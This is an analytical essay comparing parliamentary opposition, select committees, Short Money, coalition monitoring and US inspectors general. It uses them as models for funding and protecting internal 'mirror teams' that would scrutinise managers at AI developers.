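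The best evidence that opposition criticism matters comes from a larger study of what governments choose to legislate on. *The power of the loser* (Seeberg, 2022) compared 26,533 opposition questions to prime ministers with 1,520 policy changes in 316 Acts of Parliament, covering six issues, including health, crime and immigration, from 1979 to 2015. Seeberg used party manifestos and leaders' conference speeches to work out which party's position each change favoured.

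When the opposition gave more attention to an issue, the government was more likely to move policy towards the opposition's position. Seeberg estimates that one percent of the opposition's attention was associated with roughly three such changes. Seeberg gives the example of asylum policy, a minor matter in Labour's 1997 manifesto. Tony Blair's government adopted far-reaching restrictions after loud criticism from the Conservatives.

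Some of this may reflect events that worried both parties. For example, a rise in asylum claims could lead the opposition to complain and the government to act, even if neither influenced the other. But the effect varied in a way that supports Seeberg's explanation that governments make concessions to avoid losing votes over an issue. It was stronger when media attention was higher or the government was divided, and it disappeared as the government's lead in the polls grew.

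Opposition is partly for show, but it has some force because the voters watching can remove the government. Ministers who feel safe at the next election can endure it without changing course.

### Votes, a platform and the prospect of office

Shadow ministers have three sources of influence that a mirror team lacks by default. They vote, which matters when the government's own side is split. They speak in public, so a minister's bad answer can be in the news that evening. They may also soon hold the minister's job.

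The prospect of office gives shadow ministers a strong incentive to look for faults, but it also tempts them to exaggerate and to neglect serious problems that are too dull to win votes. It restrains them somewhat too, since their party may have to keep its promises and live under the precedents it sets. Labour, for example, sought humble addresses in opposition, some successfully, and later faced one in government over Mandelson.

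An employee on a mirror team who finds a flaw in the company's training plans might get no reward for it and face an awkward conversation with the head of training. The company could pay and promote people for finding such flaws, and it could send their objections to the directors. Publishing the objections would come closer to giving them the platform a shadow minister has, but would sometimes reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The company would still decide how much pressure to put on itself in each case.

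### Select committees, which have no office to win

The Commons also scrutinises government more quietly through select committees, which resemble a mirror team more closely. Since 1979, these committees of backbench MPs from several parties have followed the work of individual departments. In July 2017, 18 of the 26 committees each covered a single department, according to Dunleavy. Select committees take evidence, question witnesses and make recommendations, but cannot compel the government to change its policy.

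Because committee members come from both the governing and opposition parties, the government can't dismiss a critical report as an attack by its rivals. But the members need to agree, and Dunleavy notes that committees may avoid the questions that most divide the parties. Their access to information is better than a shadow minister's but still limited. Senior civil servants have to appear before them, but ministers may refuse, and most committees lack the staff to check what witnesses tell them.

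Committees can sometimes stop a decision they have no power to veto. They question candidates for certain public posts, and in 2017 a candidate for deputy governor of the Bank of England resigned after the Treasury Committee criticised her for giving it incomplete answers.

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell made the best-known attempt to measure the committees' influence. They studied seven committees from 1997 to 2010, when Labour was in government, and found that the government accepted about 40% of the recommendations. They also tracked 1,334 recommendations, coding each by the size of the change it asked for and how far the government carried it out. The table below shows their figures, as reproduced by Dunleavy, as percentages of the tracked recommendations. It leaves out limited attempts and cases with an unclear outcome.

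| Change requested | All recommendations | Fully or partly implemented | Clearly not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or small | 39 | 23 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18 | 12 |
| Large | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Size unclear | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The government at least partly implemented around 44% of the committees' recommendations, which Benton and Russell saw as a sign of real influence. Dunleavy calls this reading "stretched". The success rate was nearly 60% for recommendations that asked for little or no change, but only about a third for those that asked for medium or large changes. Some of the easy successes were probably what Dunleavy calls "chaff", small things that ministers already wanted to do. Even without these, he considers the committees' record creditable.

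Even the larger successes are hard to interpret. A minister may adopt a recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with the committee, and a count of adopted recommendations gives a minor improvement the same weight as one that prevents a disaster. A count can also miss influence, because an official who expects to face a committee may fix a problem before any recommendation is needed. More publicity doesn't necessarily mean more influence. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* observes that several committees became much better known between 2010 and 2015, but that it is less clear whether they had more effect on government.

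If an AI developer judged its mirror teams by the share of their recommendations that managers accepted, a team could raise its score by asking the head of security for things already in next month's plan. The developer would be tempted to use this measure because the number is easy to collect.

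## Short Money: how the opposition is paid and who can cut the payment

Short Money pays for some of the people who draft a shadow minister's questions and check the answers. The grant dates from the 1970s and is named after Edward Short, who proposed it as Leader of the House in Harold Wilson's government.

### Who gets the money and what it may buy

A party qualifies for Short Money if it won at least two seats at the last general election, or one seat and at least 150,000 votes in total. Seats it gains later, through by-elections or defections, don't count. The Members Estimate Committee, a small group of MPs chaired by the Speaker, keeps the scheme under review and lists these rules in its *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026).

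Parties may spend Short Money on research for their front bench, on developing and explaining alternative policies, and on shadowing ministers. They may not spend it on election campaigns, fundraising or recruiting members. The line between the two is unclear because the committee accepts that opposition work is political by nature and that the money can serve party political purposes. For example, a briefing attacking a minister's hospital plans would presumably qualify, but a leaflet asking for votes would not.

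The Commons pays in arrears, at most once a month. Within two months of the end of the financial year on 31 March, each party must send the House an independent auditor's certificate that it spent the money only on parliamentary business. It must also publish audited accounts. If the certificate or the accounts are late, the payments stop until the party complies. The Official Opposition must disclose more than other parties, including the names of better-paid staff who get at least half their salary from the scheme. In February 2026, after the Conservatives raised the matter, the committee dropped a requirement to name staff in the lowest pay range.

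The auditors check what the money was spent on, but nobody checks whether the research was any good. This is probably wise, because a government that could grade the opposition's work could also punish the opposition for doing it well. A company that funds a mirror team would be tempted to do the same, so it should keep the audit of the team's spending separate from any judgement of its findings.

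### The formula, worked for the Conservatives

The main payment depends on a party's seats and votes at the last general election. The Official Opposition also gets a fixed sum for its leader's office. According to ElectionGuide (2024), which takes its figures from the House of Commons Library, the Conservatives won 121 seats and 6,828,925 votes in 2024. The formula counts only complete lots of 200 votes, so the Conservatives have 34,144 lots.

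| Part of the payment | Rate in 2025/26 | Conservative entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | £22,853.25 per seat | £2,765,243.25 |
| Votes | £45.64 per 200 votes | £1,558,332.16 |
| Leader of the Opposition's office | Fixed sum | £1,064,739.30 |
| Total before travel | | £5,388,314.71 |

Funding for seats and votes comes to about £4.32 million, and funding for the leader's office raises the total to £5.39 million. Opposition parties also share a travel fund of £251,055.23 in proportion to their main payments, which gives the Conservatives roughly half of it.

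The rates rise each April by the previous December's consumer price inflation, which the UK's Office for National Statistics put at 3.4% for 2025. The 2026/27 rates should therefore be about £23,630 per seat, £47.19 per 200 votes and £1.10 million for the leader's office. The Conservative total would then be about £5.57 million.

The £4.32 million comes to about £62,000 for each of the 70 MPs on Kemi Badenoch's front bench, enough for roughly one researcher each. In Parallel Parliament's *Short Money Debate* (2016), the Labour MP Conor McGinn recalled advising a shadow defence secretary with one part-time colleague. The ministers they faced had four special advisers (political appointees who serve ministers), several private offices and hundreds of press and policy staff.

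Special advisers cost the government £17.9 million in 2025/26, according to the UK Government's *2026 Annual Report on Special Advisers*. That is more than three times the Conservatives' Short Money entitlement, and it excludes civil servants. The Treasury, a small department by headcount, employs roughly 2,000 people. Assuming each costs £60,000 a year in pay and pension contributions, its staff bill is about £120 million. The opposition has less than a twentieth of that to follow every department.

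### What the formula protects

A party knows how much Short Money it will get for the whole of a parliament, adjusted for inflation. Ministers can't reduce the payment after an embarrassing week. Losing a few MPs doesn't reduce it either. The Conservatives now have 118 MPs, but the calculation still uses the 121 seats they won.

The formula is much worse at matching money to workload. Labour received about £6.8 million as the Official Opposition in 2022/23, by Parallel Parliament's figures, well over £1 million more than the Conservatives were entitled to three years later. The Conservatives had done worse at the election, so they got less money to scrutinise a government with a far larger majority. Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative MP, objected to this feature in 2016, when his own party was in power, saying that the Official Opposition has a job to do however many seats it holds.

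A separate rule limits funding for smaller parties. A party that won five seats or fewer can receive no more than 150% of the standard staffing budget for one MP outside London, or about £395,000. Reform UK won five seats and 4,117,610 votes in 2024, so the ordinary formula would have given it about £1.05 million. The limit still applies if the party gains more MPs before the next election.

A developer that funded its mirror teams by formula would have to choose what to count, and some choices would repeat the first of these faults. For example, if funding rose with the number of objections managers accepted, a team facing a stubborn manager would get the least money when it most needed it. It would be better to base funding on the size of the function the team scrutinizes.

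### The attempt to cut it by 19%

In November 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, proposed to cut Short Money by 19% and then freeze it until the next election. The government said this would reduce the cost of politics and pointed out that many departments also faced 19% cuts. White noted in *Short money*, a comment for the Institute for Government, that all the opposition parties together could claim less than £10 million that year, so the saving would be largely symbolic.

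The comparison with departments was also misleading. Departments had until the end of the parliament to cut their spending by 19% in real terms. Opposition parties would lose 19% in cash at once, and inflation would then erode what remained. Ministers also complained that the annual cost had risen by half since 2010, from £6.3 million to £9.5 million. White traced much of this to the election results. The Liberal Democrats had joined the government in 2010, which disqualified them from Short Money and kept the bill low. By 2015 there were 314 opposition seats to pay for, up from 279, and 18.8 million votes, up from 9.8 million.

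John Penrose, the minister who defended the proposal in February 2016, had some better arguments (Parallel Parliament, 2016). At the time, Short Money rose with the retail prices index, while benefits rose with the lower consumer prices index. Parties didn't have to publish how they spent the money. UKIP was entitled to £688,000, more than three times what the Greens got, though each party had one MP.

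Labour's Chris Bryant replied that the payment was none of the Cabinet Office's business. It belongs to the House, and the Clerk of the House, who doesn't work for ministers, is responsible for it. Bryant and others also asked why the government wasn't cutting its own special advisers. Alasdair McDonnell of Northern Ireland's SDLP said the chancellor's advisers had gone from four to ten since 2010 and their cost had tripled to £700,000. Penrose answered that the total bill for advisers had fallen since the election.

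Some of the resistance came from the government's own side. Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative who had argued for more Short Money when his party was in opposition, said such a large cut in one year was unacceptable.

The government settled for less in March, when Grayling (2016), then Leader of the House, announced that the payment would follow consumer prices from then on and that parties would have to publish audited accounts. Payments to the smallest parties would have a minimum and a maximum. The changes would cut spending to 10.6% below the forecast, saving £3.6 million over the parliament. Two days later MPs agreed to the package without a debate or a vote count, according to UK Parliament's *MPs considered motion on Opposition Parties (Financial Assistance)* (2016).

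The formula alone did not protect the funding. The government had a narrow majority and could have tried to force the full cut through. But changing the formula almost certainly needed a motion in the Commons, which gave opponents time to organise and made ministers defend the proposal in public. The change of index still left the opposition worse off, because retail prices usually rise faster than the new index and the gap compounds every year.

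A governing party also has a reason not to cut Short Money, because it may soon need the money itself. Bryant said that in 2009, when Labour was in government, some people had suggested cutting the Conservatives' Short Money and Labour had refused. The head of training at an AI developer has no such reason for restraint, because they will never have to depend on a mirror team's budget. A company would need some other obstacle to a cut, such as a vote of the directors and a written explanation to whoever appoints them.

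### Questions about safeguards in 2026

The audit rules came into question in June 2026, after Peter Murrell, a former chief executive of the Scottish National Party, was convicted of embezzling more than £400,000 from the party. In the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Correspondence to Clerk of the House regarding embezzlement of funds* (2026), the committee's chair, Patricia Ferguson, mentioned speculation that some of the embezzled money was Short Money. She asked whether the safeguards were adequate and what evidence of spending the House sees besides the auditor's certificate.

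The prosecution concerned donations from the public. The SNP also received £8 million of Short Money during the period of the offences (Paterson, 2026, *Murrell scandal*), but the Clerk of the House, Tom Goldsmith, replied that he had no reason to think the system had "systemic weaknesses". According to The Herald's *Commons*, he pointed out that the money goes to the party's group at Westminster rather than to the main party, and that nobody had raised concerns with him before the case.

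There is no good evidence that anyone stole Short Money. The lack of earlier complaints is only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden theft wouldn't have produced any. The House relies heavily on auditors because closer inspection would involve its officials in the opposition's daily political work. A developer that wants its mirror teams to spend money without asking permission would have to accept a similar risk of waste.

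### Four ways to pay for a mirror team

The developer itself is the obvious payer. It could copy Short Money by writing a funding formula into its governing documents, based on a quantity that the managers being watched can't easily shrink. A later section works through a staffing formula of this kind. This arrangement is quick to set up and needs no new law, but the company still controls the money. A chief executive with a compliant board could abolish the formula at short notice, and investors might push for that in a bad year.

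A ring-fenced trust would make a sudden cut harder. The developer would hand over several years' funding in advance, and trustees whom it could not dismiss would pay the team's salaries. If the developer objected to a report, it could refuse to top up the trust, but the team would have time to finish its work and tell the directors what had happened. The trust should hold cash or ordinary investments rather than the developer's own shares, because a warning that delayed a launch could lower the share price and reduce the team's funding.

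Under a levy, every developer of advanced AI would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would employ the watchers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has long worked roughly this way. A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, requires it to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some exempt activities. It charges by the hour for work on a particular plant, at a little over $300 in recent years, plus an annual fee of around $5 million for each operating reactor. Congress sets the total budget. A plant owner who dislikes an inspector's findings therefore can't respond by paying less.

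Some of that money supports resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at a plant every day. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same access as regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way. The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, so that inspectors don't become loyal to the plant as they get to know it. A mirror team would do much the same work for a different employer.

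The levy hasn't stopped the NRC from sympathizing with the companies. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision.

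A levy would also be harder to run in the AI industry. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the fund would lose much of its money if one refused to pay or moved its training abroad. Getting them all to join would probably require a law. And the NRC can order a plant to shut, so its inspectors' questions carry more weight than a mirror team's would.

The state could instead fund a mirror team from general taxation, as it does Short Money. Congress funds many US inspectors general through separate budget lines, so that the agencies they investigate can't simply spend the money elsewhere. The developer would have no financial hold over a state-funded team, but politicians would. A government that wanted faster AI development could cut the team's funding, and one that wanted the company's secrets could use the team to get them. Developers would have reason to restrict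 the team's access to information, which is one of its few advantages over a shadow minister.

For a company acting alone, the most workable choice is probably to set its own funding formula and back it with a trust that holds two or three years of the safety team's salaries. This still doesn't pay for everything the team needs.

### Computing time and the 20% pledge

A shadow minister's researcher can do a good deal with a laptop and a telephone, but someone checking an AI model has to run the model. To find out whether it hides a dangerous ability, for example, a team may need to test it on thousands of problems, train copies of it to bring out any hidden ability, and repeat the work for each new version. This takes time on expensive chips, and without that time the team can only read the results that the manager's own staff chose to produce.

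Outside money can't easily buy a mirror team the computing power it needs. Cloud companies rent out chips, but a developer has good security reasons not to let the weights of an unreleased model leave its own systems. A mirror team with a generous trust fund would therefore still have to ask the developer for machines, often just before a launch, when the product and training teams want the same chips.

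OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Unlike a mirror team, it had no particular manager to scrutinise, but it also depended on the company's leaders for chips.

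Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with its work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

*Fortune*'s sources were anonymous, and the four-year deadline was mid-2027, so strictly it had not passed when the team closed. OpenAI could also count later safety work by other teams. But Leike's public account supports the report's main point, and outsiders had no published record of chip use to check either side's claims.

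The pledge lacked most of what protects Short Money. It had no annual schedule, so a refusal in any one month didn't clearly break it. No auditor had to certify how much the team had used, and nobody outside the company's leadership had to approve a change.

The pledge also had no equivalent of Short Money's yearly increase for inflation. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and developers have been adding chips very quickly. Suppose a company has 100 chips and promises 20 of them to a safety team. If it later owns 1,000, it can keep the promise while giving the team 2% of its capacity.

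A better guarantee would set the team's share as a percentage of current computing capacity, recalculated every quarter, and reserve some of it for the weeks before a launch. It would also have to name the models the team may run, because chips are of little use to a team that can't use the latest version. Safety teams could reasonably give back computing time they don't need, provided they can reclaim it at short notice.

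The head of computing infrastructure would most likely still operate the queue, so the mirror team assigned to that manager would have to ask the person it is investigating for the resources to do so. A developer could reduce this problem by having the directors set each team's share and internal audit check the usage records, which the machines already generate.

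## Watchers inside the executive: coalition ministers and US inspectors general

A mirror team would work inside the organisation it watches, unlike shadow ministers and select committees, which question ministers from outside the government. Some watchers already work from inside. In a coalition, one party may place a politician in or near a department its partner runs, to keep watch on it. In the United States, an inspector general works inside a federal agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress.

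### A junior minister from the partner's party

In a coalition government, two or more parties share the ministries. They usually agree on a joint programme, but each minister runs a department and knows more about it than the rest of the cabinet. Ministers can use that advantage to follow their own party's policy instead of the agreed one, which political scientists call ministerial drift.

The political scientist Michael Thies argued in *Keeping tabs on partners* (2001) that coalition parties can either accept this drift or monitor one another. A party can monitor its partner by placing one of its own junior ministers under the partner's cabinet minister. The junior minister sees what the department is planning and can warn party leaders, but usually has no right to propose legislation.

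In three of the four countries Thies examined (Italy, the Netherlands and Japan), ministers nearly always had a junior minister from a rival group, according to Wikisum's *Thies*, a summary of the article. Such pairings were much less common in the fourth, Germany, where other institutions already restrained ministers. Japan is the closest of the four to a company, because even while one party governed alone, its factions used the practice to watch each other. But those factions had their own leaders and votes, which a safety team lacks.

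Pairing a minister with a junior minister from another party doesn't prove that one is monitoring the other. Manow and Zorn (2004), in *Office versus Policy Motives in Portfolio Allocation*, point out that junior posts are also jobs that parties want for their members. Italy's Christian Democrats had on average 15 ministers and 29 junior ministers in postwar coalitions. Unless the party put two junior ministers in nearly every ministry it ran, some had to go to ministries run by other parties.

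Manow and Zorn looked for a pattern that would separate the two motives. Suppose a party has 60% of a coalition's seats, and the coalition has ten ministries and ten junior posts to share out. If the party accepts only five ministries but takes seven junior posts, it ends up with 12 of the 20 jobs, which is its 60% share. The extra junior post has compensated it for the missing ministry. If it takes six of each, it has no missing ministry to be compensated for, so it more probably wanted the junior posts for influence over policy. Using data on 11 countries from 1949 to 2004, Manow and Zorn found that some countries fit the first pattern better and others fit the second.

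Junior ministers may do little monitoring even when they have a reason to. *Reassessing the Role and the Benefits of Junior Ministers in Coalition Governments* (2025) used interviews, personal calendars and coalition agreements to study how junior ministers in Israel spend their time. Those from rival parties monitored the minister "only on the margins", either because they had no need to do more or because they were more concerned with protecting their own freedom to make policy. All the junior ministers also assisted the minister and represented the ministry. A mirror team could also end up doing little monitoring if it took on part of the manager's work, for example by running safety tests that the training department needs before a launch.

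### A committee chair from the partner's party

Coalition parties can also watch each other from parliament. Many parliaments have a committee for each main area of policy. A shadow chair is a committee chair from a different governing party than the minister's who uses the position to monitor the minister. In *Shadowing Ministers*, Carroll and Cox (2012) studied 19 mostly European democracies and found that a minister was more likely to have a shadow chair when the minister's party disagreed more with its partners.

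Chiru and De Winter (2021), in *The Allocation of Committee Chairs and the Oversight of Coalition Cabinets*, found the same in Belgium. They matched ministers with committee chairs in 11 cabinets between 1980 and 2018. The estimated chance of a shadow chair was 24% when the minister's party was close to the cabinet's average position on a left–right scale, and 70% when it was farthest away.

In total, 45% of the 120 pairings had a chair from a partner party, which is about what chance would produce. Governing parties held 79 of the 120 chairs, and about two-thirds of those belonged to a partner of the minister's party. With four to six parties in each cabinet, handing out the chairs at random would have given a similar result. The increase with distance is better evidence of monitoring than the total. But neither disagreement about the department's own policies nor the importance of those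 policies to the coalition had a visible effect, which is surprising if parties choose their chairs mainly to monitor. Chiru and De Winter, who measured both from party manifestos, suggest that manifestos may be a poor guide to parties' positions.

Sieberer and Höhmann (2017), in *Shadow chairs as monitoring device*, doubt that parties use shadow chairs for monitoring. They compared the powers of committee chairs in 15 Western European parliaments and found that most chairs have very few formal powers. Shadow chairs were also no more common where chairs had more power. Parties that wanted the posts for monitoring would presumably want them most where a chair can extract documents or delay a bill.

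Sieberer and Höhmann suggest that parties want the publicity instead. Voters may come to associate a subject with the party that runs the ministry. If a green party holds the environment ministry, for example, its coalition partner can have one of its own MPs chair the environment committee and so stay in the news about climate policy.

Chiru and De Winter reply that a committee chair can monitor a minister without formal powers, since the chair holds the most senior parliamentary post on the subject. This is plausible, because a minister may not want to refuse a request from a party whose votes the government needs. Carroll and Cox also speculated that junior ministers might leak information to committee chairs, who could then delay a bill while the parties negotiated.

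It is less clear that shadow chairs change anything. *Committee Chairs and Legislative Review in Parliamentary Democracies* (Fortunato, Martin and Vanberg 2019) tested whether the chair's party affects how closely a committee examines government bills. According to Chiru and De Winter, it found that chairs from a partner party brought no more scrutiny than chairs from the minister's own party, while opposition chairs brought more. But a later study of German state parliaments found that a committee was more likely to change a bill when a coalition partner held the chair. If the first study is right, partners inside a government examine it less thoroughly than rivals outside it, which is discouraging for a safety team made up of employees.

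### Questions between partners in the UK

*Beyond Committees* (Martin and Whitaker, 2019) examines whether coalition partners also monitor one another with written questions. It draws on 190,549 questions from the UK's Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition of 2010 to 2015, and counts how many each MP from the governing parties sent to each department.

Martin and Whitaker used the election manifestos to estimate how far the parties disagreed on each department's subject. They calculated each party's position as ln[(R + 0.5)/(L + 0.5)], where R is the number of sentences on the right-wing side of an issue and L the number on the left-wing side. If one manifesto has 20 sentences in favour of a stronger military and two against, and the other has three in favour and ten against, the positions are about 2.1 and −1.1, so the gap is 3.2. The actual gap between the two parties was largest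 on defence, at 3.89. They set the gap to zero whenever an MP questioned a department run by the MP's own party.

Martin and Whitaker's model predicts that an MP would send 7.3 questions to a department when the gap is zero and 14.2 when it is at its maximum, with other factors held constant. In one such question, the Liberal Democrat Sarah Teather asked the Conservative work and pensions secretary whether his department had assessed how benefit sanctions affected claimants' health. Martin and Whitaker argue that written questions suit coalition partners because they take an MP little effort, require a specific answer and attract less attention than a committee hearing.

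The upper end of the estimate depends on a small number of people. A Conservative ran the defence ministry, so only Liberal Democrats could have questioned it as coalition partners, and their party had 57 MPs, many of them in government. The study also counts questions without showing whether any minister acted differently as a result.

The same paper also found that MPs who had voted for a motion regretting the lack of a bill for an EU membership referendum asked about 70% more questions than other MPs from the governing parties. Most of them were Conservatives, and the effect held for departments run by either party. Disagreement seems to lead people to question even their own side. An AI developer might therefore get more from a mirror team if it hired some people who were already sceptical of the manager's plans.

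### An inspector general for each agency

American inspectors general have much stronger rights to information than a junior minister or a committee chair. Congress created the modern office after investigations in the 1970s found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where the audit and investigation units were weak. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who would report directly to the department's head and run no programmes. Congress did so in 1976 and extended the arrangement to 12 agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. One main reason was that auditors shouldn't answer to the person whose programmes they audit.

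As of July 2026, there were 70 inspectors general whose posts Congress had created, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Most cover a single agency and all its parts. Some large departments have several. The Department of Defense, for example, has separate inspectors general for four of its intelligence agencies.

This arrangement can leave the same gaps between departments as a shadow cabinet. Congress has sometimes created a temporary special inspector general to cover these gaps. The one for Afghanistan's reconstruction could trace the money through every department that spent it, while the Defense Department's own inspector general could examine only the military's part. No special inspectors general are operating now.

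A watcher can also outlast the organisation it watches. The Trump administration moved foreign aid programmes from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to the State Department, but USAID's inspector general's office continued to track the money. A mirror team would similarly need to follow its subject through a reorganisation.

### Access without the power to give orders

Under the 1978 Act, the agency's head can't stop an inspector general's audit or investigation, except in some national security cases. Inspectors general can go directly to the agency's records, a right Congress strengthened in 2016. They can also subpoena documents from outside the agency and choose their own staff. They take complaints from the agency's employees and must protect their identity. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies must certify in each regular report whether the office had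 "full and direct access to all information" it needed. An AI developer could easily copy this rule, and a mirror team that refused to sign the certificate would alert the directors to a problem.

Despite these powers, an inspector general can't order an agency to change anything. An audit ends in recommendations, and the agency's head decides whether to follow them. Investigations of individuals may lead to prosecution or dismissal, but prosecutors and managers make those decisions.

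Inspectors general get most of their influence from reporting to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. Twice a year, each one covered by the Act sends the head a report that includes earlier recommendations the agency has not carried out and how much money they might save. The head must pass the report to Congress within 30 days, and may add comments but not alter the text. Inspectors general also post most audit reports and recommendations on their websites within three days of the head receiving them.

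An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This report is known as a seven-day letter. If it says that an agency is storing dangerous material unsafely, the agency can go on storing it, but the head has a week to fix the problem or prepare to explain it to Congress, which decides the agency's budget. The letter is useful partly because this threat gives the head a reason to act before Congress receives it. A mirror team would need a much shorter deadline, because a developer could launch a model and have millions of people using it within seven days.

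The drawback of dual reporting is that managers may be less frank with an inspector general who will tell Congress what they said, and the inspector general needs the agency's cooperation to understand its work. Congress knew this in 1978 but judged the advantages to be much greater.

### What the recommendations are worth

Inspectors general are usually judged by how much money they save. House Oversight Democrats (2025) put the return in fiscal year 2024 at $18 for every dollar spent on the offices. A May 2025 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee implies that the 19 inspectors general President Trump had dismissed by then had identified about $175 billion in potential savings.

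Both figures come from the president's opponents, and they count potential savings, which can include savings that an inspector general identifies but the agency never makes. A large total may therefore reflect good detective work, or it may mean that managers have left expensive recommendations open for years. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinates the offices, keeps a public database of open recommendations, so anyone can look up what an agency has yet to do. The database is a better model for an AI developer than the savings totals, because the money a mirror team saved by preventing a dangerous release would be hard to count.

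US inspectors general have probably done less oversight since 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis showing that some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of fiscal year 2026, after staff and budget cuts. It also cites reporting that some offices now have political appointees in management posts, a break with earlier practice.

### Who controls the budget

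Each inspector general in the executive branch sends a budget request first to the agency's head and then to the president. Either can ask Congress for less. But the president's budget must include the inspector general's original figure and any complaint from the inspector general that the lower sum would "substantially inhibit" the work. Congress then gives the larger offices their own budget lines. At smaller agencies, the inspector general's money is part of the agency's account and is easier to divert.

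Comparing the two figures costs nothing and would work in a company. A chief executive who wanted to give a mirror team half of what it asked for would have to show the directors both figures.

A separate budget is less useful if somebody else can stop the payments. The inspectors general's council gets most of its money from its members, who each contribute a share of their own funding, but it cannot spend the money until the White House budget office releases it. At the start of October 2025, the budget office refused to do so. The council's shared website for reports went offline, as did the sites it ran for some individual offices. The budget office released part of the money after Republican senators, including Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected.

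### The dismissals of January 2025

Most inspectors general have no fixed term, and the rules for removing them differ from one body to another.

| Where the inspector general works | Who can remove them | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and large agencies | The president | Thirty days' written notice to Congress, with substantive reasons |
| Smaller bodies with a single head | The head | The same notice |
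| Smaller bodies run by a board or commission | The board | The same notice, and the written agreement of two-thirds of its members |
| US Postal Service | Its governors, with members of its regulator | Agreement of at least seven of the nine governors and three regulators, and only for cause, such as neglect of duty |
| US Capitol Police | Its board | A unanimous vote |

Congress added the notice rule in 2008 and strengthened it in 2022, after presidents of both parties had removed inspectors general with little explanation. The notice is supposed to give Congress time to ask whether the president is removing an inspector general for doing the job well.

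On 24 January 2025, four days into Donald Trump's second term, the White House sent emails dismissing more than a dozen inspectors general with immediate effect, citing "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice and no detailed reasons. The White House also dismissed Loren Sciurba as inspector general of the Treasury, a post Sciurba did not hold. Lawfare reports that the Treasury's office explained the mistake and asked what to do but got no clarification, so Sciurba continued as deputy and performed the inspector general's duties.

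In February, USAID's inspector general, Paul Martin, published a warning that staff cuts had left the agency unable to monitor billions of dollars of unspent aid. The White House dismissed him the next day.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to give them their jobs back. She reasoned that if she reinstated them, the president could send Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later.

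The reasoning is hard to fault, but it leaves the notice rule weak, because a president who ignores the rule gets the same result as one who follows it, only sooner. The rule would have protected the inspectors general better if a dismissal without notice had no effect and they had kept their offices, staff and access to records until the 30 days had passed. An AI developer could write such a condition into its own rules. Without one, it can usually dismiss a safety employee without telling anyone outside the company.

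A president can remove an inspector general quickly, but the law makes it harder to install a loyal replacement. When one of the larger agencies loses its inspector general, the deputy normally takes over. The president can choose somebody else, but only after notifying Congress, and the substitute must have relevant experience, such as at least 90 days in an inspector general's office during the previous year.

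### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

Congress has given some officials stronger protection from removal than it gave inspectors general. It allowed presidents to remove members of certain independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, only for cause. On 29 June 2026, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government".

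The ruling removed little protection from inspectors general in the big departments, because a president never needed cause to dismiss them. Its main effect on them is probably to prevent a reform. Some critics of the 2025 dismissals wanted Congress to require good cause in future, but courts would now be unlikely to uphold such a law. A president might also argue that the 30-day notice requirement interferes with the power to dismiss, although having to wait and explain is a much lighter restriction than having to show good cause. The Constitution doesn't limit a company's board in this way, so an AI developer could still give its watchers the protection against dismissal without good cause that independent agencies lost.

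Courts are still deciding how far the president's power reaches below the top officials. The administration has dismissed some ordinary federal employees by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of following the civil service laws. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reports that District Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October 2026, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". In August, CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* had reported that in the autumn an appeals court would consider the dismissal of two immigration judges. On 4 December, Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that another judge had let a similar challenge go ahead.

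These cases matter to inspectors general because most of their auditors and investigators are civil servants. An office can lose its leader and still finish an audit if the staff keep their jobs. If a developer protected only the head of a mirror team, the people who read the logs and run the tests would be easier to remove than the head.

### A party's votes and a legislature's attention

Coalition watchers have weaker legal rights than inspectors general but more powerful allies. A junior minister typically can't subpoena anyone or force the publication of a report. But if the cabinet minister ignores a warning, the junior minister can take it to party leaders who could pull out of the government. The Belgian figures fit this explanation. Ministers had a 52% chance of facing a shadow chair in coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, compared with 37% in coalitions that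 could spare a partner. This may simply be because parties have more to lose in a narrow coalition, but their threats to leave are also more believable there.

If the watcher's party carries out that threat and leaves the government, it loses its own ministries, so it will put up with a good deal of drift before it acts. Party leaders may also drop a junior minister's complaint in exchange for a concession on another subject. An inspector general doesn't have to worry about such bargains, and can criticise an agency on a matter that no party cares about.

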